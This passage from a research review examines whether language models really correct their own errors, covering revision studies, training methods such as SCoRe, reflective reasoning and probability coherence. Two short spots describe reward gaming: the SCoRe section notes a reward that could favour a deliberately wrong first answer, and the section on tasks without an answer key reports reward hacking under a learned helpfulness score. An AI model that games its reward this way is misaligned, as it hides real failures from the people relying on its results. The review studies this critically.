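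They also used multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge whose answers can't be checked that way. The table gives the repair and spoilage rates implied by their results. The Gemini Pro row uses Gemini 3 Pro for SAT and Gemini 2.5 Pro for the expert questions.

| Model | SAT: accuracy before and after | SAT: repaired / spoiled | Expert questions: accuracy before and after | Expert questions: repaired / spoiled |
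|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 35% → 65% | 50% / 6% | 9.5% → 12.5% | 10% / 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% → 94% | 74% / 0% | 11.0% → 13.5% | 12% / 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 79% → 93% | 68% / 1% | 13.5% → 20.0% | 17% / 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 61% → 83% | 58% / 1% | 16.5% → 23.5% | 19% / 52% |
| Gemini Pro | 97% → 100% | 100% / 0% | 34.2% → 35.4% | 16% / 27% |

On the logic puzzles, every model corrected at least half of its errors and changed few or no right answers to wrong ones. Gemini 3 Pro improved even though it started at 97%, which shows that a strong model can benefit from a review if it has a good way to check its answers.

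Accuracy also rose on the expert questions, where Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 2.5 points even though it changed 77% of its right answers to wrong ones. It still gained because 89% of its first answers had been wrong. When accuracy is that low on multiple-choice questions, replacing most of the answers almost at random could produce a gain of that size. The gain was also too small to be statistically reliable. The model was very bad at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, though the rise in accuracy alone might suggest that it had recognized some of its mistakes.

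Stav and colleagues looked for the same pattern within a large set of reasoning tasks. They had two other language models rate how much reasoning each task needed and how easily a solver could check an answer. Gains from review correlated with both ratings, slightly more strongly with ease of checking (0.65) than with reasoning needed (0.54). Tasks rated low on both, such as recommending a movie, showed little gain or a loss. The ratings are rough because they came from just two models.

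A review can also go wrong when no answer is clearly right. In the word game Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to several target words. When asked to review its clue, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed it in about 99% of turns, so it was evidently not using the review to pick out bad clues. Its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

### Noticing, locating and repairing an error

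Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, measured separately whether a model could tell that its answer was wrong and whether it could correct it. Three older models answered 500 of the harder GSM8K problems. Li kept only the wrong answers and asked each model either to judge its own answer or to check it and correct any errors. In another test, the model first tried to identify the faulty step and then received its own guess as a hint.

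| Model | Wrong answers | Recognized as wrong | Repaired in one review | Repaired with its own hint | Repaired in up to three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 57% | 17% | 27% | 20% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 168 | 82% | 27% | 15% | 68% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10% | 29% | 13% | 61% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo recognized its errors eight times as often as Claude 3 Haiku did, but repaired them slightly less often. A model can apparently repair an answer without recognizing the error, by solving the problem again and happening to get it right. The three-round results fit this explanation. If a fresh attempt succeeded as often as a single review did, three independent attempts would produce at least one right answer for about 61% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's errors and 64% of Claude 3 Haiku's, which is close to what Li observed.

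Li suggests that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, such as misunderstanding the problem, which are harder to repair than arithmetic slips. This is plausible, since a model that misreads a problem may misread it again. But the strongest of the three models made only 30 errors and repaired 5, so its true repair rate could be from about 6% to 35%. The models also classified their own errors, which is weak evidence for Li's explanation because a model may misclassify an error it doesn't understand. The experiment included only wrong answers, so it can't show whether any of these reviews would have raised overall accuracy.

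The hints lowered the repair rate for the two weaker models, perhaps because the models often pointed to the wrong step. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tried to make errors easier to locate. In their method, Thought-ICS, the model writes its reasoning one complete step at a time, and the software numbers the steps. If the answer seems wrong, the model looks for the first faulty step. The software then deletes that step and everything after it, and the model continues from what is left.

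They tested eight models with 3 to 120 billion weights. To judge whether a model had found its first error, they used three stronger models, which all agreed on the exact step in only about half of the cases. By this imperfect standard, the larger models usually went back far enough to remove the error. When models instead had to quote the faulty passage from an ordinary chain of thought, they removed all of the faulty reasoning only 30–45% of the time. They tended to pick a passage after the original mistake. Locating the first error mattered because a new attempt was two to four times as likely to succeed if it started from reasoning without errors.

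Thought-ICS improved accuracy by 20–40% over ordinary chain of thought when the model received outside verdicts on whether its answers were wrong. Part of this gain came from writing in separate, numbered steps, before any correction. The verdicts also kept the model from changing right answers, as in the experiments that Huang and colleagues criticized. But the numbered steps did help, because the version with ordinary chain of thought gained less from the same verdicts.

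Results were much worse when the models had to judge their own answers. The method then repaired 6.2% of wrong answers and spoiled 10.9% of right ones, so it could help only a model that got fewer than about 36% of its first answers right. When the models judged each answer nine times and tried to correct it only if all nine judgments were negative, they spoiled fewer right answers (6.0%) but also repaired fewer wrong ones (3.5%), so that threshold barely changed. The models also became worse at recognizing right answers in later rounds, which contradicts the constant rates that Yang and colleagues' formula assumes.

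Samanta and colleagues found that most of the damage occurred in two situations. In one, the model judged its answer wrong but then couldn't find a faulty step. In the other, it was still dissatisfied when it reached the limit on rounds, by which point it had made 77% of the initially correct answers wrong. They added a rule that restores the first answer in both situations, which turned the loss into a small gain. The rule doesn't improve the model's judgment, but treats its failure to settle on an answer as a sign that the correction can't be trusted.

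### Errors in someone else's text

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) found that language models are better at correcting errors in a user's message than errors in their own replies. Tsui placed the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's reply, then let the model continue. In the simplest example, one model corrected the claim that 1 + 1 = 3 when it came from the user, but ended its turn without correcting it when the claim was in its own reply.

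Tsui calls the difference a blind spot and measures it as the proportion of successful corrections lost when the error is the model's own. If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error but 20% after its own, the blind spot is 1 − 0.2/0.8, or 75%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. Since the error was identical in both cases, a lack of knowledge can't explain the difference.

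When Tsui appended "Wait" after the error in the model's reply, the blind spot shrank by 89% on average. With its reasoning mode switched off, Qwen3-32B reached the right answer after 4.5% of the errors planted in its replies, but after 79% when "Wait" was added. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and Tsui attributes the difference to training texts in which the writer stops and corrects a mistake. However, Tsui planted an error every time, so the results don't show how often a model would change a right answer after "Wait".

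Planted errors may also be easier to catch than the errors models make naturally. Tsui took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as someone else's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, and may have lacked the knowledge to recognize the rest. Presenting a model's answer as someone else's therefore seems to be a limited remedy.

Seeing a wrong solution can also make a model worse at solving the problem. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 models hard problems together with one or two incorrect solutions, and told them to check each solution before writing their own. Accuracy typically fell by 10–20% compared with solving the problems from scratch. On a set of competition problems from 2025, one wrong solution lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 87.5% to 81.7% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 94.2% to 90.4%. The accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B,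 a small open model, fell from 52% to 19%.

Telling the models that the solution was wrong did not remove the effect. In a puzzle that requires combining four numbers to make 24, the models' new solutions were closer in structure to the wrong one than solutions written from scratch were. This is compatible with Tsui's findings, because a model may notice an error more often in a user's text than in its own and still do worse than if it had never seen the error.

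The effect means that a model's repair rate should be judged against the share of errors it would correct by starting again. If GPT-5 corrected 82% of its errors after a review but would have corrected 88% by starting again, 82% would be a poor result. Cheng and colleagues made a similar comparison with GPT-OSS-20B. Its accuracy fell gradually as it repeatedly refined its own answers, but rose when it solved each problem several times independently and gave the most common answer. Kamoi and colleagues had asked for this comparison two years earlier, because a method that uses several calls to a model should do better than using those calls for fresh attempts.

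Seeing another model's solutions can greatly improve a model's accuracy or reduce it, depending on how good the other model is. Reitich gave Llama 3.2 a weaker model's (Mistral's) worked solutions to 500 arithmetic problems. Llama corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but changed 114 of its 419 right answers to wrong ones, so its accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. When Mistral received Llama's solutions, its accuracy rose from 35% to 85%.

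### Choosing which answers to change

Students face the same choice when they have time left at the end of an exam. In *Counterfactual Thinking and the First Instinct Fallacy*, Kruger, Wirtz and Miller (2005) found that changing answers helped on average, although many students believe they should stick with their first answer. The researchers looked for eraser marks on the multiple-choice exams of 1,561 psychology students and found 3,291 changed answers. About 51% of the changes were from wrong to right, 25% were from right to wrong, and most of the rest were from one wrong answer to another.

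For the students, (1 − a)r was about twice ah. The eraser marks can't give *r* and *h* separately, because those also depend on how many right and wrong answers the students left unchanged. But if the students first answered 75% of the questions correctly, for example, they repaired wrong answers at about six times the rate at which they spoiled right ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a lower ratio of repaired to spoiled answers than the students on both types of hard reasoning question that Stav and colleagues gave it. When reviewing its answers, it spoiled slightly more than it repaired on the multiple-choice questions and repaired about 1.5 times as many as it spoiled on the others.

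The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model, which had to criticize and revise every answer. The students chose which answers to change, and presumably changed those they had reason to doubt, such as when they had misread a question. Students might also change more right answers to wrong ones if they had to write a critique of each answer.

Kruger, Wirtz and Miller also explain why people still advise sticking with a first answer. People feel worse about losing a mark when they changed a right answer than when they kept a wrong one, so they remember the first kind of mistake better. This makes them unreliable judges of how well their own revisions work, even after seeing the results of many exams.

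Zhang tried to make revision more selective by training simple programs to predict from a model's first answer, including the model's confidence in it, whether a review would help. On the reading questions, Qwen2.5-7B got 80.8% right at first, 72.3% after revising every answer, and 86.0% after revising only those the program selected. The approach failed for Qwen3-Coder-30B on questions about cause and effect. Revising every answer raised that model's accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but using the program to select answers left it at 56.1%. Zhang calls these results exploratory because the surviving records aren't enough to confirm that the programs were always tested on different questions from those used to build them.

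## Whether training on long written reasoning produces real self-correction

Asking a model to review its answers often fails to raise accuracy, perhaps because developers had not trained the model to revise. After training, a model's final accuracy may rise because it repairs more of its wrong answers, or because it gets more answers right on the first attempt and leaves them alone. Only repairing wrong answers counts as self-correction, so an experiment has to measure accuracy both before and after revision.

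### Imitating corrections

The simplest approach is fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate sample texts. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tried it on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model that is now long out of date. The model answered competition mathematics problems, read an instruction saying that there might be an error, and answered again. The table gives repaired and spoiled answers as shares of all the problems:

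| Training | First answers right | Second answers right | Repaired | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Successful corrections by the model | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| The same, plus right answers that stayed right | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same, plus pairs of right answers | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
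| SCoRe, described below | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

After training only on its own successful corrections, the model changed more right answers to wrong ones than before, presumably because every training example began with a wrong answer. Adding examples in which a right answer stayed right made the model less likely to change its answers. In one case this effect was so strong that revision never corrected a wrong answer or spoiled a right one.

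Kumar and colleagues identify two causes. First, the examples contain the mistakes of the model that produced them, while the trained model makes different mistakes. As training went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old answers but worse at correcting its own new ones. Second, the model learns to give the best first answer it can and then barely edits it, which they call behavior collapse.

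Reinforcement learning avoids the mismatch because the model practices on its own current answers, but it doesn't prevent collapse. When the researchers rewarded only the second answer, both answers improved, but the gap between them did not grow. On the training problems, a model earns the same reward whether it corrects a mistake or answers correctly the first time and repeats that answer.

### Rewarding a change for the better

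Their solution, SCoRe, has two stages. In the first stage, the model earns a reward for a right second answer, while a penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the original model. It therefore can't earn much by improving the first answer and has to learn to revise. In the second stage, both answers earn rewards, and the second also earns a bonus for progress. If r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward for the second answer is

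r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁),

where α is a positive number, ideally above 1. With α = 2, correcting a wrong answer earns 3, keeping a right answer earns 1, staying wrong earns 0, and spoiling a right answer costs 2.

With this formula, the rewards for the two answers add up to 3 points if the first is wrong and the second is right, but only 2 if both are right. Training could therefore favor getting the first answer wrong. There was no sign of this on the mathematics problems, where 60.0% of first answers were right both with and without the bonus.

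After SCoRe training, revision raised the model's accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, whereas before training it had lowered accuracy by 11.2. Of the 15.6-point gain in self-correction that Kumar and colleagues report, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The share of wrong answers that the model corrected rose only from about 10% to 14.5%. The model had mostly learned when to leave an answer alone, which is useful but doesn't require finding an error.

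Some of the repairs were real corrections. In one example, the model had to find the remainder when 4 × 6 × 8 is divided by 7. It first multiplied the numbers to get 192 and incorrectly gave the remainder as 1. In its second answer, it replaced the 8 with 1, since 8 leaves a remainder of 1, and got 24, which leaves the correct remainder of 3.

SCoRe also did better than two simpler ways of using the same resources. A model trained to give only one answer got 61.8% right, compared with 64.4% for SCoRe's second answers. Taking the most common answer from 32 independent solutions per problem raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while taking it from 16 solutions that the model had revised once each raised accuracy by 10.5 points.

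On short programming problems, where they trained the older Gemini 1.0 Pro, most of the improvement came from fixing more wrong programs. After training, the model fixed a wrong program on 15.2% of the problems, up from 7.9%, and broke a correct one on 3.0%, down from 4.9%. So training can make a model better at fixing errors as well as less likely to spoil right answers, at least over the single round of revision they tested.

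### Learning when to revise

If restraint matters, a model might do better by judging each answer before deciding whether to change it. In *Self-rewarding correction for mathematical reasoning*, Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B to write a solution, then a verdict on it, and then a new solution only if the verdict was "wrong".

To make training examples, the researchers had the model produce many solutions and verdicts on whether they were right, then used the known answers to keep only the accurate verdicts. They attached successful corrections to the wrong solutions. They also told the model that some of its right solutions were wrong, and kept the cases in which it reached the right answer again.

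After fine-tuning on these examples, revision raised the model's accuracy on 500 competition problems from 72.6% to 77.2%. When the model was instead fine-tuned on the same number of ordinary correction examples, revision lowered its accuracy from 72.0% to 71.2%. Imitation can therefore teach useful revision if the examples also teach the model when to revise.

Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy to 75.8% before revision and 80.2% after it. But a model trained in the same way to give a single answer reached 79.4%, so the verdict and revision added only 0.8 points. They added more on two other sets of problems, 3.9 and 5.3 points.

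When checking its own answers, the final model marked 98.6% of the right ones as right but only 47.6% of the wrong ones as wrong. The second figure was 47.7% after fine-tuning, so reinforcement learning did not improve it. Later in training, most of the gains came from better first answers, and the gap between first and final answers narrowed.

Before any training, telling the model which of its answers were wrong raised its accuracy by only 1.4 points, from 65.4% to 66.8%, so recognizing errors wasn't its only difficulty. This is evidence against Kamoi and colleagues' conclusion that models mainly struggle with critique, although this small model was poor at following instructions.

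Developers can also have a model practice on its own mistakes. In *ScRPO* (2025), two small reasoning models solved more problems from a pool of their past errors as this training went on. The pool contained only wrong answers, so the result can't show whether the models also learned to leave right answers unchanged.

### How "wait" spreads without a reward for revising

DeepSeek-AI did not reward revision when it trained R1-Zero, the early model that produced the "aha moment". Reflective phrases can still become more common when training rewards only the final answer and the format, because the reward applies to the whole response.

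Suppose 4 of the model's 16 attempts at a problem are right and all 16 follow the layout. Training scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the standard deviation. For accuracy, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the right attempts, including any "wait", whether or not the word led to a correction. A phrase can therefore become common because it helps, or because it tends to appear in long attempts that succeed for other reasons.

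*DeepSeek-R1* counts ten reflective words, including "mistake", "verify" and "check", and reports that they became five to seven times as common during training. The responses also became much longer, which could explain part of the rise. "Wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. At step 8,200, the developers doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped. The longer limit may therefore have contributed to the spike in "wait".

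Models may also have started correcting themselves before reinforcement learning. Xiong, Zhang and colleagues found that base models already did so occasionally, and they suspect that the "aha moment" came from corrections in earlier training texts. DeepSeek-AI also fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1 on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning before reinforcement learning, a step it skipped for R1-Zero. Rewards on final answers therefore explain R1-Zero's reflective phrases better than they explain R1's.

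### What happens after the first answer

A model can write "wait" without changing its answer. To measure what reflections do, Kang and colleagues collected 3,427 chains of thought from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. A language model extracted the answers, first identifying what each question asked for. If the question asked for m + n, a line that gave m = 3 and n = 4 counted as an answer of 7. The extracting model didn't need to solve the problem, because a separate program compared each answer with the answer key. People checked 426 of the extractions and judged 94% of them correct.

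More than 90% of the reflections confirmed the answer they started from. For most models, fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. The rest changed a right answer to a wrong one or one wrong answer to another.

These shares understate how useful reflection is, because a chain that starts with a right answer may confirm it six times and has nothing to correct. The change in accuracy is a better measure. Reflection raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the model, so it corrected more answers than it spoiled. Qwen3-8B ended with 84.7% of its answers right. If its gain fell in that range, reflection corrected a net 8% to 19% of its wrong first answers.

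That is a small benefit from text that made up 17% to 48% of the models' tokens. The models also reflected more on easier problems, where there were fewer errors to find.

Kang and colleagues then tried cutting the reflections short. They trained one small model to detect when a chain reached an answer, and another to predict from the question whether further reflection might help. They stopped the reasoning at the first answer, or at the third if the second model predicted that reflection might help. This cut Qwen3-8B's token use by 24.5% and lowered its accuracy by 2.9 points, to 81.8%, which means about a fifth more wrong answers. On problems from the 2025 AIME competition, accuracy fell by 5 points. Confirmatory reflections may be mostly unnecessary, but it is hard to predict which reflections will matter.

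### Why training on reflections helps anyway

Models learn more from chains that contain many reflections, which is strange if reflections correct so little. Kang and colleagues tested this by cutting the same chains at the first answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. They fine-tuned two models on each version. Because they kept the total amount of text equal, the version with the most reflection covered only about half as many problems as the one with the least.

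Even so, the models trained on chains with six answers were on average 4.05 percentage points more accurate than those trained on chains with one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain. More successful reflection accounted for only 0.3 points, even though the six-answer models wrote about 5,600 more tokens of reflection per problem.

Every chain in that experiment repeated a right answer many times, so the chains may have offered few corrections to learn from. In another experiment, Kang and colleagues varied the share of training problems whose chain included a successful correction, from none to all. After a wrong answer, the chance that the next answer was right stayed at around 5% for one model and 4% for the other, regardless of the share.

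Reinforcement learning produced a similar pattern in two other models. It improved the first answers of a 7-billion-weight model by 7.7 points and those of a 32-billion-weight model by 4.6, but the contribution from reflection grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. Kang and colleagues suggest that training on reflections exposes a model to several ways of solving the same problem, which helps it solve new ones. They did not test this directly, but it would explain why a model can benefit from training on reflections and still gain little from writing them.

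### Finding the cause of an error

Some reflections may fail because they only check a result. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) sorted the steps in models' mathematical reasoning into 17 types. They distinguished checking for errors from working out why something went wrong, considering what would have happened otherwise, and changing strategy. People labeled 9,841 steps, and a language model labeled another 267,693.

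In one successful correction, DeepSeek-R1 found that its triangle had an area of 81, although the problem gave an area of 288 for just part of the triangle. It traced the error to coordinates taken from the figure's drawing code, which used a different scale, and started again. Such diagnoses were rare. After stating an answer, DeepSeek-R1 and another reasoning model, QwQ, mostly repeated their earlier reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 corrected five wrong answers, all by changing the format, while QwQ corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones.

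Chen and colleagues then took 62 cases in which one of these models had failed to correct a wrong answer. They cut each chain after the first wrong answer and used instructions and examples to make the model identify the cause of the error, consider alternatives and adjust its strategy. The models corrected 43 of the 62, or about 69%.

The models could evidently solve many problems that they had still gotten wrong after their usual checks. But all 62 answers were wrong to begin with, so the experiment can't show how many right answers the same instructions would have made wrong. Asking the models for the cause of an error may also have suggested to them that there was one. And some of the 43 corrections might have come from any new attempt, so Chen and colleagues don't credit a particular kind of reflection.

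A newer model, MiniMax-M2, did somewhat better without such instructions. Its correct solutions contained more checking than its incorrect ones, which was not true of the earlier models. It still rarely identified the cause of an error.

### Changing approach partway through

Reflections that change the whole approach are closer to the popular idea of an "aha moment". In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) looked for such reflections in more than a million chains of thought, generated by three fairly small models at many points during reinforcement learning. GPT-4o judged whether each chain abandoned one strategy for another.

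| Model and task | Chains that changed approach | Accuracy without a change | Accuracy with a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 2.65% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 1.50% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, mathematics | 5.04% | 45.7% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, cryptic crosswords | 1.22% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, sliding-block puzzles | 14.32% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

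Models rarely changed approach, and in mathematics their accuracy was much lower when they did. The crossword results looked better, but the difference was not statistically reliable once the researchers accounted for which clue the model was solving.

A change of approach doesn't necessarily cause the failure. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared chains about the same mathematics problem, the disadvantage of chains that changed approach fell from 18 percentage points to about 8 for the smallest model. The remaining gap could still arise because a chain that has already gone wrong is more likely to change course. They conclude that these changes are symptoms of unstable reasoning, which fits the results, but the comparison can't show how those chains would have ended without the change.

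They also had the smallest model answer each problem again after a cue that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." Its accuracy on the mathematics problems rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, with larger gains on problems where it had been uncertain. But across all the problems, it corrected about 23% of its wrong answers and replaced about 23% of its right answers with wrong ones. Accuracy rose only because the model had started with twice as many wrong answers as right ones.

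### Correction before the first answer

Kang and colleagues didn't count anything before the first stated answer as reflection. If a model miscalculates a length, notices two lines later, fixes it and then states the right area, their method records a correct first answer and no correction. Some of the improvement in first answers after training could therefore come from better self-correction before the answer is stated. The search for changes of approach might also miss such corrections, because fixing a length doesn't change the strategy.

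Some evidence suggests that models can learn to catch errors at this stage. *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the damage a step does by having a model continue many times from the same point and counting how often it reached the right answer. In one chain, the success rate fell from 89% to 19%, but no single step made a clear difference. Another test compared 27 possible next steps from the same point. Half led to the right answer about 94% of the time or more, and only two had a success rate of 50% or less.

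They used such measurements to train a small add-on for each of three reasoning models. The add-on scores each new passage of up to 2,048 tokens. If the score is too low, the software deletes the passage and the model writes another from the same point.

| Method | Qwen3-14B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reasoning | 54.5% | 25.1% | 56.7% |
| Making the model reason longer | 53.6% | 23.0% | 59.5% |
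| Rejecting passages at random | 54.5% | 20.9% | 60.3% |
| Rejecting passages with the trained add-on | 64.6% | 30.5% | 66.8% |

The add-on raised average accuracy on five sets of competition problems by 5.4 to 10.1 percentage points and used 21% to 40% more tokens. Simply making the three models reason longer lowered accuracy for two of them, so the gain came from choosing which passages to replace.

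This method corrects errors before the model answers, but it differs from a person rereading a draft. The add-on scores a passage without writing a criticism, and the rejected passage disappears, so it can't influence the next attempt as the wrong solutions did in the experiments by Cheng, Zhu and colleagues. The result shows that a model's own weights, with a little extra training, can help detect bad steps, but not that reasoning models usually do this in the text they write.

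### Work without an answer key

All of these experiments used tasks whose answers a program could check, and the training relied on such checks. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro leave open whether their findings would hold for open-ended reasoning. Many requests, such as requests for advice, have no single right answer, so developers need another way to reward good responses.

*DeepSeek-R1* describes training with rewards from a separate model that scored how helpful each response was. That model scored only the final summary, so a revision in the reasoning could earn a reward only by raising the summary's score. In one run, these scores rose while the trained model's results on programming problems got worse. DeepSeek-AI found that long training on such scores could lead to reward hacking, and used them only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. Without a reliable check, a model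 may therefore learn to make revisions that raise its score without correcting its errors.

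## Whether written reasoning makes a model's separate beliefs agree

Researchers can test coherence even when they have no answer key. They ask a model related questions in separate conversations and check the answers against a rule of probability. For any two events A and B, for example, coherent probabilities satisfy

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0.

If a model's four answers give 0.15 instead, at least one has to change, whether or not A and B happen. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) tested four models of the time against rules like this. The models often broke the rules, and in the same systematic ways as people do. They did not write long chains of thought, so the results can't show whether reasoning models are more coherent.

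### The law of total probability

The earlier formula for beliefs about trucks and weight limits was one case of the law of total probability, which in its general form is

P(X) = sum over all z of P(z) × P(X if z),

where the z's are possibilities of which exactly one is true. In October 2026, Potash used the law to test models on possibilities that they had to infer from a text.

In one item, three news sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close by the end of the year. One of them, the Vigoum Gazette, reports that it will not. Careful sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55% of the time. The text describes the sources' track records but doesn't say whether the Gazette is careful. From the figures in the text, the Gazette has a 0.258 chance of being careful. The plant has a 0.114 chance of closing if the Gazette is careful and a 0.374 chance if it is careless,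 so its overall chance of closing is

0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

These are the correct values. To test a model, Potash asked it for all five probabilities in separate calls, then compared its direct answer about the plant with the figure calculated from its other four answers. If a model gave the correct values for those four but answered 0.40 for the plant, its answers would be incoherent. Because the correct values were known, Potash could measure accuracy separately.

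The study measures the gap between the two figures in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). On this scale, a move from 1% to 2% is about as large as one from 33% to 50%. The gap between probabilities of 0.40 and 0.307 is about 0.41 in log-odds. Near 50%, a log-odds gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

### Results for seven models

The other items were about machine faults, battery tests and fictional versions of multi-part factual claims. Some texts stated every number, while others used words such as "usually". All seven models answered the same 1,590 prompts.

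| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Rewording noise | Average error | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 6,700 |
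| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 1,100 |

For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the average gaps were only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points.

The estimates of the persistent gap and the rewording noise come from items that Potash asked in three wordings. Gaps of +0.4, −0.1 and −0.3 for one item count as noise because they average zero, while gaps of +0.3, +0.4 and +0.5 are mostly persistent. Noise rarely averages exactly zero across three wordings, so the calculation also subtracts the noise expected to remain in the average.

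The persistent gap gives extra weight to large contradictions, so it can be larger than the average gap. DeepSeek V4-Pro was almost exactly coherent on most items but far from coherent on a few. The persistent gap was statistically distinguishable from zero for GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5. The estimate for Claude Opus 5.5 was zero, but the data are compatible with a value as high as 0.14.

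Models were nearly coherent when an item only required a calculation. When items about news sources, machine faults or batteries stated every number, no model's average gap exceeded 0.055. On fictional claims described in words, the average gap reached 0.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.80 for Claude Haiku 5.5. Each of those claims was true only if all its parts were true, so the models had to estimate several probabilities themselves and combine them.

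A model can give every part of a calculation correctly and still get the answer wrong when asked for it directly. One question asked how likely a battery was to keep most of its capacity if it was charged slowly, whichever production line it came from. Technicians had mostly used slow charging on batteries from the older line, which held up better under it. In separate calls, DeepSeek V4-Pro gave the correct share of batteries from each line and the correct success rate for each, which combine to 0.605. But when asked directly, it answered 0.6735, which is the success rate among the batteries that technicians had charged slowly. GLM 5.3 made the same mistake about fast charging.

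When a model's direct and calculated figures differed by more than 0.5, its direct answer was on average 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the truth as when they differed by 0.1 or less. But which figure was more accurate varied by model. When the two figures were far apart, the calculated one was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini 3.8 Flash but only 28% of the time for Claude Haiku 5.5. Across all items, it was closer in 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model. Replacing every direct answer with the calculated one would therefore make a model's answers follow the rule without reliably making them more accurate.

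Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, compared ways for models to take in new evidence. Some came close to exact probability calculations, while others seemed to follow learned rules of thumb, which often led to better results on later tasks. The researchers infer that the models' assumptions about the world were wrong, so exact calculations based on those assumptions gave poor answers.

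### Longer reasoning and coherence

In Potash's experiment, the models that wrote more reasoning were not more coherent. The two most coherent models wrote the least, while Grok 4.7, GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote 9 to 18 times as much and were less coherent. This is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning, because the models come from different developers and differ in many other ways.

Comparing different questions within one model is also misleading, because a hard question can cause both longer reasoning and a larger contradiction. Comparing the three wordings of a single question is fairer, and the wordings that produced longer reasoning did not produce more coherent answers. The correlations between the length of the reasoning and the size of the contradiction ranged from −0.08 to +0.13, and none was distinguishable from zero.

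However, no model ran with its reasoning switched off, so the first few hundred tokens could be very useful even if the next few thousand add nothing. The comparison between wordings covers only the differences in reasoning length that rewording happened to cause, and with 83 cases per model, it could miss a small effect.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested GPT-5 at minimal and high reasoning effort, along with DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The models estimated patients' risk of a disease, first without some piece of information and then with each value it might take. By the law of total probability, the first estimate should equal the weighted average of the others. The gap between the two was usually much larger for the models than for a simple statistical program trained on the patient data. No model was consistently the most coherent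 across the four medical tasks, so high effort did not guarantee coherence. High effort did make GPT-5 the most stable when the request was reworded.

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, tested a different rule on questions that require two facts, such as where the director of a certain film was born. The rule is that a model should be at least as confident when the question names the director as when it doesn't, because there is less to get wrong. They had the reasoning model Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking answer each question 16 times and measured its confidence as the share of those attempts that gave its most common answer. It was less confident on the easier version 31% of the time. In further tests, chain of thought made confidence a better guide to whether answers were right but did not make it coherent. How often a model repeats an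 answer may not match how strongly it believes it, so part of the incoherence could come from measuring confidence this way.

### Turning reasoning on and off

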